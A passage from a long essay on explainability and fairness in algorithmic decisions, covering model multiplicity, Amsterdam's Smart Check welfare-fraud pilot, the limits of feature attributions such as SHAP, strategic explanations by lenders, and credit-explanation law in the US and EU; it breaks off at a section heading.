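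By this reasoning, arbitrariness is more serious in a welfare office than in a bank, because someone the city turns down has nowhere else to apply. The lender could reduce it by running several equally good models and sending any case where their results differ to an officer, though the officer may be no more consistent than the models. As Black, Raghavan and Barocas point out in *Model Multiplicity* (2022), an organisation with many equally accurate models can choose the one with the smallest disparities between groups. So a lender that wrongly refuses far more newcomers than other applicants can't say that accuracy required it until it has looked for an equally accurate model with smaller disparities.

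### Reasons that would support the decision

A model could treat groups equally, make the same decisions as every competing model and still refuse people on indefensible grounds. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that a person refused credit is owed a justification, meaning the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules that apply to them, and an argument connecting the two. An account of what happened inside the model doesn't provide this.

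Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, or how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, or the reasons that support it. Nobody expects a judge to report the brain activity or stray thoughts that accompanied a decision, but a judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should be held to the same standard, and wants courts to read the existing European rights to an explanation this way.

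In the loan example, "delinquency, 3 points; inquiries, 2.5 points" describes the cause of the refusal. To justify it, the lender would have to identify the missed payment, explain why it bears on the applicant's ability to repay, and defend a policy of refusing anyone with more than a 12% chance of default. The inquiries would be harder to defend, because an applicant who asked several lenders for quotes was being careful with money. The lender would need evidence that inquiries predict default even among people comparing rates, and without it should stop using them. Requiring justification can rule out a reason even when the letter reports it accurately, which a test of faithfulness can't do.

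Górski's evidence that technical explanations fail comes largely from studies of professionals. Lawyers who saw the output of SHAP, LIME and similar methods did not know how to interpret it, and tax lawyers found such explanations completely unlike the material they usually work with. Applicants would presumably understand them no better, but these studies did not test whether justifications would help applicants more.

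A bigger problem is that a justification can be sound but unrelated to the decision. The letter about "employment stability" might persuade a court even though the model never used employment data. In one of Górski's examples, a technical explanation attributes 40% of a rejection to the applicant's age of 55, and Górski accepts that such information can help someone prove discrimination. A lender that only had to provide acceptable reasons would leave the age out. Górski also suggests that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against fabrication, but a lender with something to hide would want a tool that writes acceptable reasons fluently. The applicant therefore needs reasons that both influenced the model and support the refusal.

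### The case against predictive decisions

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan go further and question whether institutions should make such decisions by prediction at all. They examine eight real systems that use machine learning to predict what individuals will do and then decide their cases accordingly. They raise seven objections that they consider hard for any system of this type to overcome.

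Labels can miss the real aim of a decision, and training data can differ from the people the system will judge. A good prediction also may not lead to a good decision. A defendant who is likely to miss a court date might need a reminder or bus fare, and a risk score does not show whether jail would work better. People also adapt to the score, as when borrowers stop comparing quotes to avoid credit inquiries. Technical adjustments cannot remove the disparities between groups, and giving people a serious chance to contest each decision would use up much of the money that automation saves.

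The remaining objection is that people's futures are not very predictable, with or without machine learning. In ProPublica's data, for example, COMPAS labeled 65% of defendants correctly, while predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for 55%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to deploy such a system.

The usual reply is that human decision-makers also predict, and often do it worse, as the bail studies by Kleinberg, Angelova and their colleagues suggest. Removing the model would leave the decisions to the same judges. This reply is strong where somebody has to make a prediction and the model has done better in a fair test, but weaker where no such advantage appeared, as in Dane County. An institution may also have options besides a model and a person's hunch, such as checking cases at random.

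The objections are also stronger for some uses than for others. A lender can correct its model after seeing how thousands of loans turn out, and an applicant can try another lender. A welfare office that predicts who has made a false claim finds out whether it was right mainly for the people it investigates, and its mistakes affect people who may have no savings.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to meet nearly all of these concerns at once. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit the person's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's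 first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher proportion of faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city also wanted to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much in benefits has to repay the excess.

The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had earlier used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

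For Smart Check, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that adds up contributions from its inputs, much as the loan example does. The model used 15 inputs, including assets and previous benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee then checked the flag, another investigated and a third made the final decision.

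The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the code and results. Its analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, identifies two weaknesses in the training data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

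The city then had to decide what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Of those with nothing to investigate, share flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
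| Of those flagged, share with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but Dutch applicants by the last, because a larger share of the flags against Dutch applicants were mistaken. The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict between measures, but over race rather than nationality.

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That aim is reasonable, but the measure does not guarantee equal treatment for honest applicants. Suppose 10% of all applicants in each of two groups are wrongly flagged. If half of the first group and 80% of the second have nothing to investigate, an honest applicant's risk of being flagged is 20% in the first group and 12.5% in the second.

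### Who judged the system

| Who | What they judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte | The proposed model | Approved it |
| The Participation Council, 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others | Whether the city should run such an experiment | Called for an end to it in March 2022 |
| The city's analysts | Bias in the first model, May 2022 | Found heavy bias |
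| The city's analysts | Bias in the corrected model | Found it fair enough for a pilot |
| Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally | The premise of the project | Rejected it |
| Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs | Whether to go on after the pilot | Stopped it in November 2023 |

The objections came from the people the system would screen. The Participation Council pointed out that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent and called the algorithm "disproportionate". In response to its members, the city cut the number of inputs and dropped age. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, rightly credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm but omits its conclusion that the algorithm was disproportionate. Better safeguards might not have changed that conclusion. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically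 disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust in welfare AI only slightly and did not change people's basic rejection of it. Elected politicians had even less say, as the city council learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start.

The first test used applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers for bias. They erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often.

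To correct the model, the analysts reweighted the training cases. Among cases labelled worthy of investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one, and they did the reverse among the other cases. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap in the proportion of flags that were mistaken grew, as it must when the underlying rates differ, and parents fared worse relative to other applicants than before. De Zwart had warned that reweighting could leave smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, exposed to undetected bias.

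### The pilot and its end

In mid-2023 the city ran the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

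Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising the cut-off, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men, and the model wrongly flagged 88 of the women and 72 of the men, a gap of 22%. An unbiased model would produce a gap of at least that percentage almost one time in five. With twice as many wrongful flags in each group, it would do so only about one time in twenty. Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports states that the model had fully replaced them, so that the city could no longer compare the two directly.

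Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, though he conceded that the city could not say for certain the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink stopped the project and later said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The city estimated that the work had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

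The pilot served its purpose by exposing the failure after 1,600 applications instead of after years of use. Outsiders could also learn from it, which is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems exist. But none of the earlier safeguards had predicted the failure. Anyone could trace how the model reached a particular score, and the bias test on past applications had come out well, but the problem appeared only in new applicants' results, broken down by group.

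Stopping the model did not make the screening fair, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch applicants. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, says that going back was itself a decision, and the consultant Jiahao Chen asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human agents. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminates, and says the council had always said so. She did not see this as an argument for the model, and would have preferred the city to work on problems such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living. The city has promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but has postponed it several times.

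## Transparency and technical validity: what a clear explanation can prove about a decision

Amsterdam's officials could trace any score that Smart Check produced, but they discovered its bias only by counting wrongful flags. Many people expect more from transparency, usually because of an argument like this one:

1. An explanation shows the model's reasons for its output.
2. People can tell good reasons from bad ones.
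3. People who read the explanation can therefore catch bad decisions.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) quotes a medical example from the paper that introduced LIME. A model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME highlights sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. This supposedly lets the doctor judge whether to trust the model.

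This works only if the explanation is technically valid, meaning that it is a sound measurement and supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The doctor has to assume that the highlighted symptoms show how the model behaves, and that whatever influences the model's prediction is also related to flu. Either assumption can be wrong even if LIME's calculations are correct.

### What an attribution reveals about the model

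*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that feature attributions do not, in general, reliably predict how changing a feature will affect the score, though people often use them that way. Lowering card use may not reduce the score even if card use has a large share in a refusal, and changing it may still affect the score if its share is zero.

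To see why, suppose a model's only input is the share of available credit an applicant uses. The reference applicant uses 10% and the new applicant uses 60%.

| Card use | Points added by model A | Points added by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (reference case) | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 5 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 60% (the applicant) | 4 | 4 |

The attribution gives card use 4 points under both models, because the shares must add up to the gap between the two applicants. But if the applicant cuts card use to 50%, the score falls by 0.8 under model A and rises by 0.5 under model B. The attribution depends on the two ends of the comparison, while the applicant wants to know how the score changes near one of them.

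The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A complete method produces shares that add up to the difference from the reference case. With a linear method, if a model adds up one function per input, each input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP meets both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the reference case to the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two ways a model might behave near the applicant, such as rising or falling with card use, there is a model that behaves each way, and both models receive the same attribution. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore has no guarantee of identifying the model's behaviour more reliably than by guessing at random.

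The result holds only if the input can take more than a few values, the reference data include values outside the range the person is asking about, and the possible models include functions whose slope can change, as it can in ordinary neural networks. For a linear model, an attribution shows which way the score will move. The theorem also covers only the worst case: it proves that the inference fails for some models, but does not establish whether the lender's model is one of them.

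Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They used attributions to guess whether a small increase in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which examine only the model's behaviour near the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

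Such mistakes can affect research as well as loans. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit to survival, which such values do not establish. They recommend instead changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a model's sensitivity to a group of ten pixels more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms, provided that the output cannot change faster than the input. A lender could easily do this, but an applicant can't run the model.

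*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising, since nobody should expect one number per input to capture a complicated function. The paper proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and recommends giving shares to groups. In the loan example, a short history and high card use would get 4 points as a pair instead of 2 each. This describes their joint effect more accurately, but the applicant would still need to know that changing either one removes all 4 points.

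### From the model to the world

Even a perfect description of the model may say little about borrowers. Suppose the lender's file contains two figures for each applicant's credit card. The balance includes debt carried over from earlier months, which predicts default, and this month's spending, which doesn't. A separate entry records this month's spending alone. If z is the carried debt and η is the spending, then

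balance: x₁ = z + η

spending: x₂ = η

best model: x₁ − x₂ = (z + η) − η = z

The best model gives the balance a weight of 1 and spending a weight of −1. Spending affects the calculation as much as the balance does, although it has no relationship with default. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable, because it improves a prediction by removing noise from another input.

An applicant who carries $1,000 of debt and has spent $3,000 this month is exactly as risky as a reference applicant who carries $1,000 and has spent $1,000. The attribution is +2,000 for the balance and −2,000 for spending. A loan officer would take this to mean that the high balance counted against the applicant and that heavy spending counted in the applicant's favour. Both statements describe the calculation correctly, but the officer might reject an excellent model because it seems to reward spending,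 or conclude that big spenders are safe borrowers.

A counterfactual explanation has the same problem. The model would give the applicant a better score if spending rose and the balance stayed fixed, but spending another $500 would also add $500 to the balance and leave the score unchanged.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out what popular methods output in a noisier version of this problem.

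| Method | What it measures | Gives importance to the suppressor? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients, LIME | How the output responds to changes near the case | Yes |
| SHAP, Integrated Gradients | Shares of the gap from the reference case | Yes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Relevance passed back through a network's layers | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanations | The smallest change that alters the decision | Yes |
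| Partial dependence plots | The average output at each value of an input | Yes |
| Permuting or removing inputs | The loss of accuracy without the input | Yes |
| Pattern, FIRM, M-plots | How the input and the output vary together in real data | No |

If the noise has standard deviation s₁ in the informative input and s₂ in the suppressor, with correlation c between the two, the suppressor's weight is −c × s₁/s₂ times the informative input's weight. With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in the informative input, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large in magnitude. Looking only at the largest weights would therefore not solve the problem, though weights, unlike Shapley shares, also depend on the units of measurement.

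The methods in the last row succeed because they use the data as well as the model. Pattern, for example, calculates the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the loan example the output is z, which varies with the balance but not with spending, so spending gets zero. Some versions of the Shapley value also pass, depending on how they define the worth of a group of inputs.

Tests of faithfulness can't catch the error of inferring that a figure important to the model must also be important to whether people repay. Without the spending figure, the model is left with z + η and makes worse predictions, so a removal test correctly confirms that spending is important to the model.

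This matters most when the input is a protected characteristic. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a marker in the body that indicates a disease but has a different normal level in men and women. The disease is equally common in both, and the model uses sex only to adjust the marker. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. Afroogh and colleagues describe a loan model that uses age in the same way, to remove age-related variation from other inputs. An explanation that attributes 40% of a refusal to the applicant's age, as in Górski's example, is good evidence that the model used age, but it doesn't establish that the model treats older people worse than equally reliable younger ones. To establish that, someone would have to compare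 the results for the two groups.

The algebra covers a linear model and a suppressor unrelated to the outcome. Real suppressors usually carry a little information about the outcome, and Wilming and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much importance they should get in that case. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, offer a partial fix for non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a simple model around one case, as LIME does, then checks how each input varies with the simple model's output among similar training cases. It highlighted fewer irrelevant pixels than other methods on artificial images and on brain scans with artificial lesions. However, it needs enough similar cases in the training data, and an input that passes the check may only correlate with the outcome.

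### Accurate explanations that people cannot use

The argument for transparency also depends on people recognising bad reasons. In experiments, clinicians and other users often missed a model's errors even when they had an explanation. Suppressor variables create the opposite risk, that an expert will object to a reason that sounds absurd but improves the prediction.

Afroogh and colleagues describe a language model that chose protocols for brain scans, with heat maps marking the words in each request that had influenced its choice. Removing those words made the model perform much worse, so the maps appeared faithful. But expert reviewers found that the maps often missed the clinically decisive terms and emphasised generic ones. Even specialists could not tell whether the model had learned the wrong words, the maps were incomplete, or the removal test was misleading. Haufe and colleagues'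 work suggests that the generic words might also have helped the model interpret the others.

An explanation can be accurate but tell its reader nothing new. A radiologist who has found a lesion on a mammogram needs to decide whether to order a biopsy. A good saliency map highlights the lesion, which the radiologist has already seen, so it doesn't help with the decision.

More detail would not necessarily help. A lender could send the applicant its complete model and claim to have hidden nothing, but few applicants could use it. Afroogh and colleagues call this a paradox because deep explanations of complex models are faithful but incomprehensible, while simple ones are comprehensible but incomplete or false.

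But an explanation can be incomplete without being false. The counterfactual about card use leaves out nearly everything about the model, yet it is true. The paradox holds for anyone who wants one explanation to convey the whole model. An applicant with a specific question can often get a short, accurate answer. The difficulty then is that someone has to decide which questions the lender must answer.

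### When the explainer has something to hide

That choice is a serious problem when the two sides want different things. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation. A bank that has refused a loan expects the applicant to use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to offer one that nobody can contest.

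A bank can choose among different explanations without lying, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The bank can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the reference data and even the model, and each choice can change the explanation. On a standard set of German credit records, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a more complex model, a random forest, performed about equally well and agreed on 94% of predictions. Even when the two models agreed about a patient, the explanation method SHAP could give a different explanation for each model.

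Suppose the lender's model adds 3 points to the score of anyone who has recently moved to the country. If the lender explains a newcomer's refusal by comparing them with approved long-term residents, the explanation attributes 3 points to newcomer status. If it compares the same person with approved newcomers, the explanation attributes zero points to that status, and the letter lists only financial reasons. Every number in both explanations is correct. Bordt and colleagues give a similar example with two groups of loan applicants, in which changing the reference data moves almost all of the attribution from one input to another.

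Providers can also deceive deliberately, as Slack and colleagues demonstrated in 2020. Many explanation methods run the model on artificial records that resemble no real applicant. A dishonest provider can change how the model treats those records without changing any real decision, so the explanations look innocent while the model continues to discriminate. An examiner who reads the code might discover this, but it is much harder to object to a lender that has picked the most convenient of several respectable methods.

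Bordt and colleagues also doubt that explanations can earn trust in this setting. People come to trust an expert whose explanations hold up over time, and the expert has a reason to be truthful because a false explanation would eventually damage the relationship. But a loan applicant gets one letter and usually cannot test it.

They conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the explanations. Even a basic check that the explanations match the model requires permission to run the model, and an examiner with that permission can test its decisions directly. For example, the examiner could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that are identical except that one applicant in each pair is a newcomer. If the lender refuses 80 newcomers whose counterparts it approves, the examiner has strong evidence of unequal treatment without using SHAP.

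This is convincing for faults that affect many people, but less so for a fault in one person's file. The model could treat all 1,000 pairs perfectly and still refuse the applicant because of a stranger's missed payment, and a letter citing the payment would expose the mistake. Bordt and colleagues are right that the lender has little incentive to be helpful, but the applicant can check a specific claim against their own records.

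### Interpretable models and the question of accuracy

One remedy is to use interpretable models, which need no separate explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in an influential 2019 paper that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use them instead of explaining opaque models. Afroogh and colleagues recount one of Rudin's examples, in which a method produced heat maps to explain why a picture of a dog might be labelled "husky" and why it might be labelled "flute". The two maps were almost identical, but someone who saw only the first might have thought that the "husky" label was well founded.

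Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate. Bordt and colleagues' diabetes data fit this view, since the simple regression did about as well as the random forest. Gjølbye and colleagues, however, write that models with built-in explanations, such as networks that compare an image with typical examples, often perform worse than conventional ones and usually require complete retraining. Both claims may hold in different areas, because a credit file already consists of meaningful inputs, while an image model has to learn meaningful features from the image.

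A lender can measure what interpretability costs on its own loans by training an opaque model and an interpretable one and comparing them on the same past borrowers. If mistakes cost $59 per applicant with the opaque model and $60 with the interpretable one, the lender pays $1 per applicant to be able to follow the calculation. Many people would think that worth paying. They might hesitate if the difference were $20, or if the models screened for cancer and the interpretable one missed more cases.

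Haufe and colleagues criticise Rudin's position on different grounds. They call the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability misleading because simple models are harder to interpret than people assume. The model that subtracts spending from the balance is very simple, but people would still misread its weights. Haufe and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret a model correctly without knowing how its inputs relate to one another in the data.

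The example of the refused loan supports them. Anyone can add up the applicant's points by hand, but the sum doesn't determine whether a letter with room for two reasons should mention card use. An interpretable model makes the calculation clear and harder for a lender to misdescribe. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be less open to manipulation for this reason, though they knew of no research testing this with a provider that had something to hide.

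### Testing decisions instead of explaining them

Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts verify AI systems' outputs than have the systems explained to users, and they take medicine as their model. Clinical trials showed that acetaminophen (paracetamol) works, so doctors have safely prescribed it for decades without fully understanding how. Patients rely on a doctor's judgement and do not need to study pharmacology. Similarly, panels of qualified people would test an AI system against their field's standards, certify it for particular uses, record its performance and keep challenging its outputs after release.

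They also consider having experts check the explanations, but reject this compromise because an expert's approval can't make an unfaithful explanation faithful and would only lend it authority.

Testing shows whether a system makes good decisions, which is what most people care about. But a lender cannot easily run the equivalent of a drug trial, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an expert asked to verify one refusal has no right answer to compare it with. A certificate also describes only average performance. If a lender's model is right 95% of the time, an applicant whose case it got wrong gains nothing from the certificate and still needs to know what to dispute.

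Whether an accurate system needs an explanation depends on what it predicts. Afroogh and colleagues claim that a system with perfect accuracy would need none in practice, but the American health algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues would have sent help to the wrong people even if it had predicted cost perfectly. An explanation that the scores represented predicted spending, not illness, would have alerted a doctor to the problem.

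### Explanations for debugging and contesting

Most of these critics accept that explanations are useful to developers. Haufe and colleagues mention a study by Lapuschkin and colleagues in which explanations helped to reveal that an image classifier was relying on a watermark. The heat map only needed to show where to look, because a developer can test for such a problem by removing the watermark and running the model again. A misleading explanation is more serious for an applicant, who may lose a home because of a misleading refusal letter, than for a developer, who loses an afternoon.

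An explanation is most useful for contesting a decision when the recipient can check it against something the provider doesn't control. Loan applicants can check a lender's claim that they missed a payment in this way, but not its claim that recent credit inquiries predict default.

Bordt and colleagues cite Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's argument that counterfactual explanations can help people understand, contest and change decisions without opening up the model. Haufe and colleagues warn that advice on how to change a decision concerns the model's output and may not affect the outcome the model predicts. An applicant who stops asking other lenders for quotes will get a better score but will be no more likely to repay, and may end up with a more expensive loan.

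### Explanation quality as a proxy for system quality

*Explanation as Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper by Groth, Cochez and colleagues, takes the argument for transparency further and proposes to measure an AI system's performance by the quality of its explanations. The method is meant for tasks with few known answers, such as predicting whether a legal appeal or a clinical trial will succeed. Evaluators would rate each explanation on qualities such as soundness, coherence, clarity and persuasiveness, and combine the ratings into a score for the system. The paper compares this with peer review, in which reviewers examine the evidence and reasoning when they cannot know whether the conclusion is true.

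To show that the idea was feasible, the researchers used one trial of an experimental drug for Alzheimer-type dementia. They asked language models to explain why the drug was more effective than the standard treatment, with one set of explanations meant to be sound but unclear and the other persuasive but unsound. Other language models acted as judges and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For soundness, two judges gave the sound version a 4, and two gave the unsound version a 1. But when the researchers told the judges to respond as lay readers, Claude 3.5 Haiku cited a lack of medical knowledge and raised the unsound version's scores from 1 to 3 for soundness and from 1 to 4 for persuasiveness.

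The demonstration shows that language models can often recognise a bad argument. It does not test whether systems with better explanations make better predictions. If anything, it gives reason to doubt that they do, because the models wrote both good and bad explanations for the same claim about a drug, so the quality of the explanation varied without any change in whether the claim was true.

The proposal is most promising when the answer follows from the explanation and someone can check every step. A valid mathematical proof establishes its theorem however the author found it. Similarly, when a language model adds up an applicant's income from thirty bank statements, an officer who confirms each figure has also confirmed the total. But no explanation can prove that the applicant will default. At best it makes the prediction more credible, and a system that has learned to write convincing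 arguments will make wrong predictions more credible too.

Before using explanation quality as a proxy for the accuracy of predictions, the lender would have to test whether the two are related. It could take old loans with known outcomes and compare the 100 decisions with the best-rated explanations with the 100 with the worst. The ratings would be informative if the model was right in 95 of the first group and 70 of the second, but nearly useless if it was right in 83 and 81. The lender would have to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the model, and more often if it rewarded developers for high ratings. But Groth and colleagues want the proxy mainly for tasks where nobody has enough known outcomes to make this comparison. Evaluators would then have to test it on a similar task, such as clinical trials that have already finished, and assume that the relationship also holds for the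 new task.

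## What the law requires of an explanation

Since the 1970s, the United States has required creditors to give reasons when they refuse credit, and several overlapping laws in Europe now give people a right to an explanation. These laws differ in who has to explain, which decisions they cover and what the explanation must contain.

| Law | Who has to explain | Decisions covered | Required content |
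|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | The creditor | Refusals of credit and some other unfavourable changes | The principal reasons |
| General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (EU) | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can be a credit agency | Decisions with significant effects and no meaningful human involvement | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" |
| Consumer Credit Directive (EU) | The creditor | Credit assessments that use automated processing | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effect on the decision |
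| AI Act (EU) | The organisation that uses the system | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Data (Use and Access) Act (UK) | The organisation that makes the decision | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision |

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Congress added the American duty to explain credit refusals to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and Regulation B implements it. A creditor that refuses a loan must send an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes in the law's history. Congress expected creditors to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve or correct mistakes.

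The official interpretation of Regulation B requires a creditor's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the creditor may not leave out a principal reason. The letter about employment stability would therefore break the rules. But the creditor does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a bare list such as "delinquency, recent inquiries" can comply. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, though it suggests that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender in the example could name all four factors, but a lender whose model uses dozens has to choose which ones to name.

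The interpretation gives two example methods for choosing factors and allows others. The creditor can look for the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with either applicants who barely passed or all applicants. Suppose these two groups have the average risk points below. The table combines a short history and high card use because they add points only when they occur together.

| | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
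|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short history with high card use | 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

A letter with room for two of these items would list "delinquency and inquiries" if the lender compared the applicant with people who barely passed, and "short history with high card use, and delinquency" if it compared the applicant with all applicants. The regulator gives both methods as examples, but only the second letter would lead the applicant to check the card balance.

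In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stated in guidance that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions by complex algorithms. A lender could not excuse a vague letter by citing its model's complexity. The CFPB withdrew this guidance in 2025, along with much other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation did not change, so the duty remains. But applicants have lost a clear official statement to cite, and lenders have less reason to expect the CFPB to enforce the duty.

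A larger change came in April 2026, when a final rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice that looked neutral could count as discrimination if it disproportionately hurt a protected group and the lender could not justify it. The rule kept the notice requirement and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. Suppose that counting credit inquiries leads a lender to refuse far more people of one national origin without making its predictions any better. Each letter that cites inquiries is accurate, but no single letter reveals the pattern. The effects test was the part of Regulation B that dealt with such patterns, and an accurate explanation cannot replace it.

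Some states go beyond the federal notice. Colorado's law on AI decisions has been delayed and is due to take effect in January 2027. As passed in 2024, it required a company that used AI in an adverse decision about credit, jobs or housing to give the principal reasons, state how and how much the system had contributed, and describe the data and its sources. It also let people correct wrong data and, where feasible, appeal to a human reviewer. California's privacy regulator has adopted its own rules on automated decisions, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

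### When a score is itself the decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

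These rights are of little use if the company that calculates a score can claim that somebody else made the decision. A woman known in the case as OQ asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, to give her information about her score and delete some of her data. SCHUFA said that its business partners made the actual decisions. A data protection authority rejected her complaint in 2020, and the German court that heard her appeal referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

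The CJEU (2023) ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. The agency would have no decision to explain, and the bank could not explain the score because banks generally do not know how the agency calculates it. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

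The court gave no figure for how strongly a bank must draw on a score. Suppose 100 applicants have scores above the lender's cut-off, and its officers refuse 97 of them. The officers may be deferring to the model, or they may be careful officers who might have refused most of these people without it. In the Dane County trial, judges' decisions usually matched the algorithm's recommendation even when they had not seen it, so the rate of agreement alone would have greatly exaggerated its influence. A court would need to compare decisions made with and without the score to measure its influence, and few lenders have that evidence.

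The same problem arises when a company claims that a person made the decision. Rijo quotes guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities that require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". A loan officer who confirms every refusal without studying the files does not take the decisions outside Article 22, but would leave the same record as an officer who studies each file and agrees with the model every time.

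### Uber's drivers and Britain's new rules

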